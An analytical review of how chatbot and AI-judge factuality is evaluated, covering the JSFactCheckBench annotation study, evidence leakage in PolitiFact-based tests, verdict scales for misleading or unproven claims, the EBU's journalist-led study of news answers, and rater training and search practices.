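*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* records the date, sources and importance of every claim in JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set released in October 2026. The work began with 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. The answers to 39 of them could change over time, and 21 of those could change within a year.

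Eleven models supplied 170 answers, two for each question. Software split the answers into claims, and 1,913 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and claims that made no sense. The reference time for each claim was the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim included its own date.

The researchers accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, which they fixed before searching. It covered:

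- government bodies, universities, companies and other organisations using Japanese web addresses that are open only to verified organisations
- 73 media organisations listed by Japan's newspaper association
- 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia cited at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections

For each claim, software searched the web and kept up to ten pages from approved sites. These did not include blogs or two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have revealed the verdict.

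Three professional annotators independently checked every claim. Each read the question, the whole answer and as many of the pages as they needed to decide. They labelled the claim supported, refuted or not enough information, and saved the passage they had used. They also recorded whether the claim answered the question directly, added related information or was irrelevant. Each claim took about nine minutes across the three annotators and cost about $7.50.

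| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Impossible to evaluate, such as an opinion | 175 | 9.1% |

If one annotator found evidence and the other two found none, that evidence determined the label. This makes sense because a passage on a long page is easy to overlook, but it also means one annotator's misreading could outweigh two colleagues who had rightly found nothing. Two people later relabelled 50 claims with high agreement, but they worked from the original passage, so that check tested how well people read the evidence, not whether they would have found it.

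Annotators followed a special rule for claims that something had not happened. For example, they marked the claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced extreme heat for April 2024 as "supported" if none of the pages mentioned such an announcement. This avoids GopherCite's difficulty with negative claims, but the lack of a mention in ten pages is fairly weak evidence that something didn't happen.

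The approved list gave all the annotators the same evidence and kept out anonymous pages. But an approved page could still be wrong, and a company's website may be biased about whether its own product works. The list may also help explain why 29% of the claims were labeled "not enough information", even though only two claims had no pages at all. Some of the missing evidence may have been on unlisted sites or in PDF files, which the researchers left out because reading them took too long.

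Menick and colleagues rejected a fixed list of approved sources for GopherCite because even good sources contain errors and no list covers every claim. For grading chatbots, a reasonable compromise would be to have raters start with approved sites and let them use another source if they record why they trust it.

### Finding the passage

The researchers then tested six AI models on the 1,738 claims that evidence could in principle settle. They scored each model with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the model's F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of claims deserving that label that it found. Because macro-F1 is a simple average, a rare label counts as much as a common one. These are the scores when the models saw each claim without a date or the rest of the answer.

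| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Page containing it | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

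All six models did fairly well when they had the passage that the annotators had used, and the best and worst scores were only 0.08 apart. When the models had to find the passage among several pages, the gap grew to 0.25. Llama-3.1-Swallow did barely better with ten pages than with no evidence, while the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, scored almost as well with ten pages as with one.

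A developer who tests an AI judge only on ready-made passages could therefore pick one that fails in practice. Even the ten-page test was easier than a real search, because the researchers shortened each page and made sure the deciding passage was still there.

Stating the reference time changed the scores by at most 0.063, sometimes for the worse. Three of the six models showed no significant change in any test. Raters and developers need the date to know what a label means, but adding it to a prompt doesn't ensure that a model uses it.

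All six models were also less accurate on main claims, those that directly answered the question, than on side remarks. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy when it read a full page, at 74.6%, but got only 67.0% of main claims right, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. A developer who cares most about main claims might prefer GPT-5.1.

### Seeing the rest of the answer

The largest drop came when the researchers also showed the models the question and the chatbot's full answer. Given the deciding passage without these additions, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported, close to the true share of 53%. With them, it labelled 93% as supported, and its score fell from 0.741 to 0.370. The other three open models showed a similar bias. GPT-5.1's score fell only from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's from 0.761 to 0.750.

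The prompt included a warning that the answer might be wrong and that agreement with it was not evidence. The open models seem to have treated agreement as evidence anyway. A claim always agrees with the answer it came from, so this resembles counting two reports based on one source as two sources.

But judges sometimes need the surrounding text to work out what "it" or "most states" refers to. A developer can replace such references with what they stand for when splitting the answer into claims, then show the judge only the rewritten claim and the evidence. The four open models were small, at 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. A developer can easily check this by running the same judge with and without the full answer.

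### When the evidence contains the verdict

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center summarised *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek rated claims that PolitiFact had already checked. For each claim, the models chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or responded that they didn't have enough information.

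Without help, the models scored between 0.14 and 0.38 on macro-F1 across 6,137 claims. Models built to reason at length did only slightly better than ordinary ones. The researchers also tried giving models web search, summaries of PolitiFact's articles, or both. The table shows the four models they tested in all these ways, with six summaries per claim.

| Model | No help | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Both |
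|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Search helped the OpenAI models a great deal but didn't help the Google models, which almost never cited a page and so may not have found anything useful. The summaries helped all the models, and DeVerna and colleagues concluded that these models are limited more by a lack of access to the right information than by their ability to reason about it.

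The way the researchers made the summaries weakens that conclusion. GPT-3.5 condensed each PolitiFact article into a paragraph, and the researchers added PolitiFact's rating at the end. For each claim, software retrieved the most similar summaries, and the top six included the right one 98% of the time. A model could get most of the ratings right by finding the matching summary and copying its last few words. GPT-4o chose the correct rating for 86% of the claims, fewer than if it had copied the rating every time the right summary was retrieved.

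Some of the gain from web search may have the same explanation. About 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the rating. Vykopal and colleagues reworded their claims to make the original fact-checks harder to find, yet about 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations still cited at least one fact-checking site.

It is fine to use an existing fact-check to answer a user's question. Politicians repeat claims, so recognising one that PolitiFact has already rated saves work. The fact-check's source list can also lead a rater to the original documents. But a high score on such claims doesn't show that a model could have reached the verdict from those documents alone.

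A fairer test would give models the documents that PolitiFact used, without its article or rating. Another would use claims that nobody has checked before, as JSFactCheckBench did. The second takes more work because people first have to determine the correct verdicts.

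## What a verdict says: false, misleading or unproven

Even a rater with good evidence can record only what the available labels allow. Systems for grading chatbots often have only two or three labels, and usually none for an answer that misleads people with true statements.

### Three questions on one scale

PolitiFact's scale runs from True through Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False and False to Pants on Fire. The ratings depend on more than accuracy. A Half True statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes something out of context. A Mostly False statement contains some truth but ignores facts that would give a different impression. A Pants on Fire statement is both false and ridiculous.

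PolitiFact's editors answer three questions with one rating: whether the statement is accurate, how serious any error is, and whether the statement leaves a false impression. The Washington Post's Pinocchio ratings also combine these questions. The Post can give One Pinocchio for telling the truth selectively, and Two for significant omissions or exaggerations, even if it finds no factual error. Three usually means a significant factual error, and Four is for "whoppers".

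A reader who sees only the rating can't tell which problem the fact-checker found. *Beware of deception* (2023) reproduces a Florida Democratic Party advertisement claiming that Rick Scott cut education "to pay for" corporate tax breaks. PolitiFact rated it Half True, partly because it was unclear whether the tax breaks had anything to do with the education cuts. It gave Trump's claim about environmental awards the same rating because he had exaggerated one award.

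Labels for grading chatbots are simpler than fact-checkers' verdicts. FActScore's raters decide only whether the evidence supports a claim. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) uses AVeriTeC, a collection of claims whose four labels include one for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

| System | Labels | True but misleading | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Six, from True to Pants on Fire | Middle ratings | No separate label |
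| Washington Post | Checkmark, One to Four Pinocchios | One or Two Pinocchios | Not on the main scale |
| FactCheck.org | None | Explained in the article | Explained in the article |
| FActScore | Supported, not supported | No label | Counts as not supported |
| JSFactCheckBench | Supported, refuted, not enough information | No label | Not enough information |
| AVeriTeC | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting or cherry-picked | Only if the evidence is cherry-picked | Not enough evidence |

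A shorter scale can still mix several questions. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), experts on the environmental impact of products marked whether each chatbot answer contained anything "incorrect or misleading", and said yes for 37.2% of them. Some said they might mark an accurate answer this way because of its explanation or formatting, so the 37.2% isn't a rate of factual errors.

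### The argument over ratings

Fact-checkers have argued about ratings for years. Alexios Mantzarlis, who had run a fact-checking site that used ratings, covers both sides in a 2017 Poynter article on Lim's study. Readers like ratings because they are clear, and search engines can use their structure. Ratings can also improve the reporting, because a politician who gets a bad one may complain angrily, which gives the journalist a reason to build the strongest possible case.

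But some readers look only at the rating. Mantzarlis also points out that choosing a rating is an editorial judgement, and that editors' standards may drift over the years. Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, admitted that ratings "aren't perfect" but thought they helped people who wanted to know how accurate a statement was. Angie Holan compared them to critics' ratings of films and restaurants, which draw readers into a longer review.

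Holan's defence works for a newsroom because the rating comes with a longer review. It is weaker for training a chatbot, where the developer may keep only the rating. But the developer still needs structured labels, since nobody can average thousands of articles. A sensible compromise is to use several simple labels, one for each question.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges also struggle with the middle ratings. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on claims that PolitiFact had rated and found them less accurate on Half True and Mostly False than on the more extreme ratings. Those models are now old, but a better model would still have to guess how PolitiFact's editors had weighed an omission against an error.

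### False and unproven

The opposite of a false claim is true, while the opposite of an unproven claim is also unproven. A rater who is about to choose "false" can therefore ask whether the evidence supports the opposite claim. To rate as false the rumour that the vaccine caused DMX's heart attack, a rater would need evidence that it didn't, not just a lack of evidence that it did.

Chatbots also make this mistake. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, gives an example in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not given one.

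Newsrooms that put the burden of proof on the speaker may rate an unsupported accusation harshly. That is fair criticism of a politician who should have had evidence before speaking. But if a developer turns that rating into a "false" label in a training set, the model may learn to deny something that nobody has disproved.

When a rubric has only two labels, raters must put unproven claims under one of them, and their choice can change the score greatly. The table shows the effect on the 1,738 checkable claims in JSFactCheckBench.

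| What the grader does with the 559 unproven claims | Share of claims counted as true |
|---|---|
| Counts them as true | 85.6% |
| Leaves them out | 78.8% |
| Counts them as false | 53.5% |

Counting unproven claims as true rewards a chatbot for making up details that nobody can check. Suppose it writes a biography with six true claims and four false ones, which scores 60%. If it replaces the false claims with inventions about the person's private thoughts, the score rises to 100%. Counting unproven claims as false removes that reward but penalises true claims that are hard to look up. With a third label for unproven claims, the developer can count them before deciding how to score them.

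### When the evidence points both ways

Missing evidence and conflicting evidence also need separate labels. More searching may settle a claim that lacks evidence, but may not help when a rater already has good evidence on both sides.

Xu tested whether AI judges use these labels when they have them. Xu gave the judges a detailed description of the label for conflicting evidence, told them not to pick a side in such cases, and showed them three examples. A panel of three AI judges still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of 150 claims (18.7%) that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting. Four models working alone did so for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. The models made the same mistake about as often when the correct label was "not enough evidence".

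The judges sometimes detected the conflict but did not reflect it in their verdicts. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models answered yes for about two-thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. A developer who adds the label to a rubric should therefore also test whether the judge uses it.

Some of these mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. One claim was that "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel chose "refuted", and many fact-checkers would probably do the same. Agreement among AVeriTeC's annotators had a kappa of 0.62 across all four labels, but there is no separate figure for conflicting claims. Xu began to recheck those labels but didn't finish. Splitting the mask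 claim into one about healthy people and one about these patients would avoid the problem.

### Misleading answers made of true claims

An answer can mislead people even when evidence supports every claim in it. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context justify.

ChatGPT came close to a pure example when the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better. It wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analysed extreme weather events in 2024". The researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 of them, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. A strict rater could mark the word "analysed" false. Suppose ChatGPT had left it out:

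"Researchers recorded 219 extreme weather events in 2024. They found that climate change had intensified 25 of them."

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Researchers recorded 219 extreme weather events in 2024 | Supported |
| They found that climate change had intensified 25 of them | Supported |
| *Implied:* climate change did not intensify the other 194 | Not enough evidence, because nobody studied 190 of them |

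A grader who checks only the two stated claims would score this answer 100%. But the answer is misleading, because a reader would probably treat the unstudied events as unaffected and conclude that climate change intensified about 11% of all the events. The researchers found an effect in 86% of the events they studied. That figure may not hold for all 219 either, since the events with enough information to study may not be typical.

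The order of true statements can also mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, who broke up with her partner Mike after he was violent towards her, and later went out with John. If the story first says that she went out with John, this seems to have provoked the violence, and some of the blame shifts to Amy.

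When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot about Musk's alleged salute, Copilot implied that the public reaction had led to his resignation as an adviser to Trump. There was no evidence that it had.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that when a grader splits a text into claims, the claims can preserve the text's truth but lose what it implied. Formal methods work better on arithmetic. VeriFin, a system the survey describes, uses logic software to check financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods compared with it accepted between 6 and 92.

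### Testing claim-by-claim graders

Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 books and television transcripts with accurate summaries. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each summary into events. Software shuffled the events, and the model rewrote them as a smooth story, adding one event at a time as though each followed the last. People checked a sample and found that at least 96% of the stories differed in meaning from the original summaries and at least 98% still contained the original events.

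The researchers then measured how often a grader scored an accurate summary above a reordered one. Random guessing would give 50%. FActScore, which splits text into atomic claims, scored 50.5%. Two graders that check whole sentences did slightly better, at about 56%. The best result was 64.2%, from GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary and source together.

FActScore also used GPT-4o mini in this test, so much of the difference must come from splitting the text into single claims. Newer models would probably do better when they read the whole text, but no model can notice that claims are in the wrong order if it sees only one at a time.

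Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts, and it beat the other claim-by-claim graders by more than 8%. A human grader can check the order too by adding the claim "Mike was violent before Amy went out with John" to the list to verify, but this won't catch an omission.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes with information missing. Under the original instructions, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors", the judge detected 16.4% of the omissions. Deleting that line lowered detection to 13.1%, while telling the judge to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. Under all three sets of instructions, the judge gave false alarms on 12.1% of complete notes.

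*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) introduces a test of misleading news previews and uses the full articles to show what each preview left out. A chatbot's answer has no full article to compare it with, so graders need lists of essential points like those Wanner and colleagues made. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that even such a list is too simple if the grader checks each point separately, because separate checks can't capture how the points should be ordered or grouped.

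### What 271 journalists found

The largest test of chatbots by journalists assessed more than whether answers were true or false. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. All of them asked the same 30 questions, taken from real audience searches, and some added their own. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible.

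In total, 271 journalists reviewed 3,062 answers. They rated each answer separately for accuracy, sources, the distinction between opinion and fact, added opinions, and context. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could "materially mislead the reader" and minor if not.

The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. There were 23 sets of ratings because the Finnish broadcaster worked in two languages.

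| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sources | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Opinion that could seem to be the broadcaster's | 6% | 2% | 15% |

If minor problems count too, 81% of answers had at least one. Questions about changing or disputed news led to the most problems. Excluding problems with sources, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

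The 45% figure depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources. The rate for the other three chatbots together was about 34%. EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the finding by giving 45% as the rate of misrepresentation. The 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or unsuitable source. Among answers that cited a participating broadcaster, 15% misrepresented its content through significant inaccuracies.

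### How consistent were the journalists?

The EBU took several steps to keep the ratings consistent. Journalists received written and video briefings with examples of minor and significant problems for each question. They didn't know which chatbot had written an answer, and they judged it by the facts on the day it appeared. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that the evidence supported every significant problem and that the journalist had classified it correctly. The teams compared similar cases, went back to the journalist when necessary, and sent the data to a central team for another check.

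This should have removed many false alarms. It would have been less useful for finding problems that journalists missed, because the teams concentrated on problems already marked significant. The methodology also gives no figure for how often two journalists independently reached the same rating.

The differences between broadcasters are too large to be luck alone. Each set contained about 120 answers, so if every broadcaster had the same true rate of 45%, nearly all the results should fall between about 36% and 54%. They actually ranged from 26% to 67%. The EBU thinks that chatbots may have done worse in some languages and that some journalists may have been stricter, and it warns against using the results to rank countries.

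The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, because they were judging how chatbots used their own work and were campaigning for stricter rules. Hiding the chatbots' names prevented favouritism between companies, but the broadcasters could still have been too hard on all of them. The results describe chatbots from mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced.

In the BBC's tests, the share of chatbot answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362 answers) in December 2024 to 37% (of 237) in the new study. The improvement is more impressive because the BBC used paid versions of three of the chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second.

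We can't learn much from the companies' published responses. Reuters asked them for comment, but its story, carried by The Express Tribune (2025), quoted only earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on hallucinations, or false statements generated by a model. Perplexity's website claimed 93.9% accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the study had tested its default free version.

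The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a repeat. It was still using the October 2025 figures at a Geneva event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Full Fact has started something similar on a smaller scale. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency over time. Many answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, leaving out the caveat that a user elsewhere would need.

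### Turning the toolkit into a rubric

The EBU's toolkit sorts the problems that journalists found into 38 types, with a definition and at least one example for each. Many of them would be useful in a rubric for any chatbot, including some that a simple true-or-false check could miss.

| Type of problem | Question for the rater | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology | Are events in the right order and correctly placed in the past or future? | Gemini treated Trump's re-election as a possibility after it had happened |
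| Cause | Does the evidence show that one thing caused the other? | ChatGPT blamed the wrong set of tariffs for the 2025 stock market fall |
| Scope | Does the claim apply as widely as the answer suggests? | ChatGPT gave the UK's seven bird flu cases as the total for the UK and Europe |
| Missing fact | Would the missing fact change what a reader concludes? | Copilot left out a diver's death that had delayed the recovery of a sunken yacht |
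| Missing viewpoint | Does the answer leave out an important side of a dispute? | Copilot reported one side of a radio debate about Chinese exports |
| Overconfidence | Is the answer more certain than the evidence allows? | ChatGPT called Marine Le Pen's situation a turning point in French politics |

A developer would have to adapt the toolkit before using it to calculate scores, because its error types overlap and raters could count one mistake twice. For example, when Copilot used a 2006 article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, it both gave outdated information and cited an outdated source. Raters should record the mistake once and list both types as causes.

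The number of types in each category is also a poor guide to importance. Fourteen of the 38 types concern sources, and only two concern omissions. Some types, such as crediting a broadcaster for a news agency's report, mainly protect broadcasters, and a developer may not need them for subjects other than news. The toolkit doesn't weight the types, but raters can also apply the study's distinction between minor and significant problems.

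### A verdict form with separate fields

A practical form could have four fields. Raters would fill in the first for every claim, the second only for refuted claims, and the last two once for the whole answer. The times are rough estimates for one rater grading an answer with ten claims.

| Field | Choices | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Supported, refuted, conflicting, not enough evidence | 30 minutes |
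| Seriousness | Minor, major | 1 minute |
| False impression | None, or a sentence stating what a reader would wrongly believe and why | 5–10 minutes |
| Certainty | About right, too certain, too hesitant | 1–2 minutes |

The estimate for evidence comes from JSFactCheckBench, where each annotator spent about three minutes on a claim, with the web pages already collected. EBU's journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, partly because its sources were hard to trace. Nobody has timed the other three fields, but if the estimates are right, they would add 7 to 13 minutes to a half-hour job.

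For the answer about extreme weather, the rater would mark both claims "supported" and leave the seriousness field blank. In the false impression field, the rater would write, "Climate change intensified only about one in nine extreme weather events. The answer omits that researchers studied only 29." Another rater could then check that note against the source, which is much easier than deciding whether "misleading" is the right word.

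Raters may still disagree about what an ordinary reader would conclude. For an important test, the developer could show the answer to a few people and ask what they learned from it. Raters could usually skip the false impression field for short answers to simple questions.

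## Training raters and settling their disputes

Two raters can read the same evidence and fill in a verdict form differently. Newsrooms rely on editors and past rulings to settle most of these differences before they publish.

### How editors settle a rating

Before PolitiFact publishes a rating, the writer has to defend each step to a panel of editors who didn't do the research, which makes a weak step harder to miss.

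The editors also ask how PolitiFact has handled similar statements, a record the outlet calls its "jurisprudence". For example, PolitiFact rated the claim of a 21% pay raise for Congress Mostly False because only office budgets had gone up. If someone later claimed that judges had received a raise when only their office budgets had gone up, the earlier ruling would support the same rating. An editor who wanted a different rating would have to explain how the cases differ.

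Precedents can also spread a mistake from one ruling to the next. Published corrections help, because readers can report an error and the panel can meet again. A developer who overturns a precedent should relabel every claim that raters decided under it, which is only possible if each label records the precedent used.

PolitiFact's panels are usually unanimous, but this is weak evidence that their ratings are reliable. The editors hear the writer's proposal before they vote, so their votes aren't independent. Developers can avoid this by having raters label each claim on their own before discussing it.

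### Working conditions for raters

Many of the people who rate chatbot answers work for contractors and have far less support than a PolitiFact writer. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. Of the workers who had a set time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all the workers surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Median pay was $15 an hour.

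A union campaigning for better conditions ran the survey, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer. The survey also covers many kinds of data work, not only fact-checking. But the complaint about time is plausible. JSFactCheckBench's annotators needed about three minutes per claim even with the web pages already collected, so a rater given three minutes for a ten-claim answer can't check it properly.

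Raters may also have to judge subjects they don't understand. Google's contractors once told people rating Gemini to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", according to Android Authority. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that under new instructions, raters had to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. The note helps only if someone reads it and passes the claim to a specialist.

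OpenAI's contractors work from written guides, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. Under one guide, responses should give "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear and suitably warm style, so contractors have to weigh accuracy alongside other qualities. Under another, contractors must escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. A similar rule for factual claims could send a disputed drug dose to a doctor.

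Some contractors have lost this work for using AI to do it, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Banning chatbots makes sense here because a rater who copies a chatbot's verdict may repeat the mistake they were supposed to catch. But a ban is hard to apply to fact-checking when search engines put AI summaries above their results.

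Some AI training work pays better and attracts more qualified people. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes underemployed writers, people with new advanced degrees and corporate professionals facing layoffs. Their subject knowledge should help, but it doesn't mean they know how to check a website.

### Reading sideways

In lateral reading, fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar website almost immediately and open new tabs to find out who runs it. Someone who reads vertically stays on the page and judges it by its content and appearance.

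In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

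Another task used an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and reduce job opportunities. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the Employment Policies Institute, which the site names as its parent and whose research it describes as nonpartisan.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
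| Average score for judging the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for judging the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score on minimumwage.com before any hints (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the institute | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. Most of the ten historians read the article closely instead. Seven commented on its references, and several took its citations to medical journals as a sign that it was trustworthy. Fifteen of the 25 students thought the College was the more reliable source, often because its page looked scientific or was easy to read.

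Some historians tried to read laterally but searched badly. One typed "minimum wage.com" into Google and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added "conservative?", got more of the same and went back to the original site.

Fact-checkers took longer than the other groups to sort through search results, according to Digital Promise, an education nonprofit. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint, which means reading the list of results before choosing one.

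The groups were small, and the researchers chose sites whose backers weren't obvious, which gave lateral readers an advantage. The scores measured whether people found out who was behind a site, not whether they could tell if its claims were true. A lobbying firm can publish an accurate article about food prices. Lateral reading helps a rater decide how far to trust a source, but the rater may still need to check its figures.

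People can learn the skill fairly quickly. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, one of several studies listed by the Digital Inquiry Group, the successor to Wineburg's research group at Stanford, tested six 50-minute lessons in judging online sources, given by high school teachers in one school district. In a comparison of about 500 students, those who took the lessons improved more at judging websites than similar students who had ordinary classes. Paid raters might learn faster or slower than teenagers, but six lessons would cost a developer little.

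### When searching makes people more gullible

Searching the web doesn't necessarily help. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans rated the central claims of popular news articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. They judged most of the articles within two or three days of publication, and some participants had to search for evidence first.

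The researchers couldn't wait for newsrooms to check such recent articles, so they had panels of professional fact-checkers rate the articles and used the most common answer as the correct one.

In studies 1 and 5, one group searched and another didn't. In the other three, each person rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of "true" ratings.

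| Study | Articles | Effect on false or misleading articles | Effect on true articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published in the previous 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Published in the previous 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | The articles from study 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Recent articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Recent articles, with search results recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

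In study 1, searching raised belief in false articles from roughly 30% to 36%. In study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated an article true made the opposite change.

Study 5 suggests a reason. A browser extension recorded participants' Google results, and the researchers rated the news sites in them by NewsGuard's reliability scores. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Searching increased belief in false articles when at least 10% of a person's results came from unreliable news sites, but not when all of them came from very reliable ones. People who searched badly may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the results caused the belief.

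The choice of search terms strongly affected whether unreliable sites appeared in the results. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of the searches for "engineered famine" did. Publishers of unreliable news copy each other's unusual phrases, so a search for one of these phrases can return several sites that seem to confirm the story.

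People who pasted in the headline or web address ran the same risk. Their searches returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. But they made only about 9% of all searches, which means they accounted for roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site. Teaching people not to paste in headlines would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Some of the false articles were hard to judge. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42), and the effect was weaker for articles they most agreed were false. When the researchers kept only articles whose label would stay the same if one checker changed their mind, the effect was no longer significant in two of four studies. Study 5 also lost 62% of the people assigned to search, compared with 20% of the others, so its larger effect is less certain. The experiments took place between 2019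 and 2021, and search engines have changed since then.

Searching also increased belief in true articles, which matters for grading chatbots because most chatbot claims are true. If the effects in study 1 also applied to 1,000 chatbot claims, 44 of them false, raters who searched would accept about 69 more of the true claims and two or three more of the false ones. Their overall accuracy would rise, but they would catch fewer errors.

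### Telling raters how to search

Participants in these experiments were told to use a keyword search, look for another source and prefer the highest-quality evidence. If they couldn't find a source they trusted, they were to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". A rater following that rule could rely on a copy of the false story. But an extra experiment with different wording had similar results, so removing that sentence probably wouldn't solve the problem.

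More specific search instructions for raters could include these:

- Describe the subject in ordinary words instead of pasting in the chatbot's sentence, and leave out any unusual or loaded phrase.
- Read the list of results before opening one.
- Find out who runs an unfamiliar site by searching for its name elsewhere.
- Look for evidence against the claim as well as for it.
- Choose "not enough evidence" if no trustworthy source turns up.

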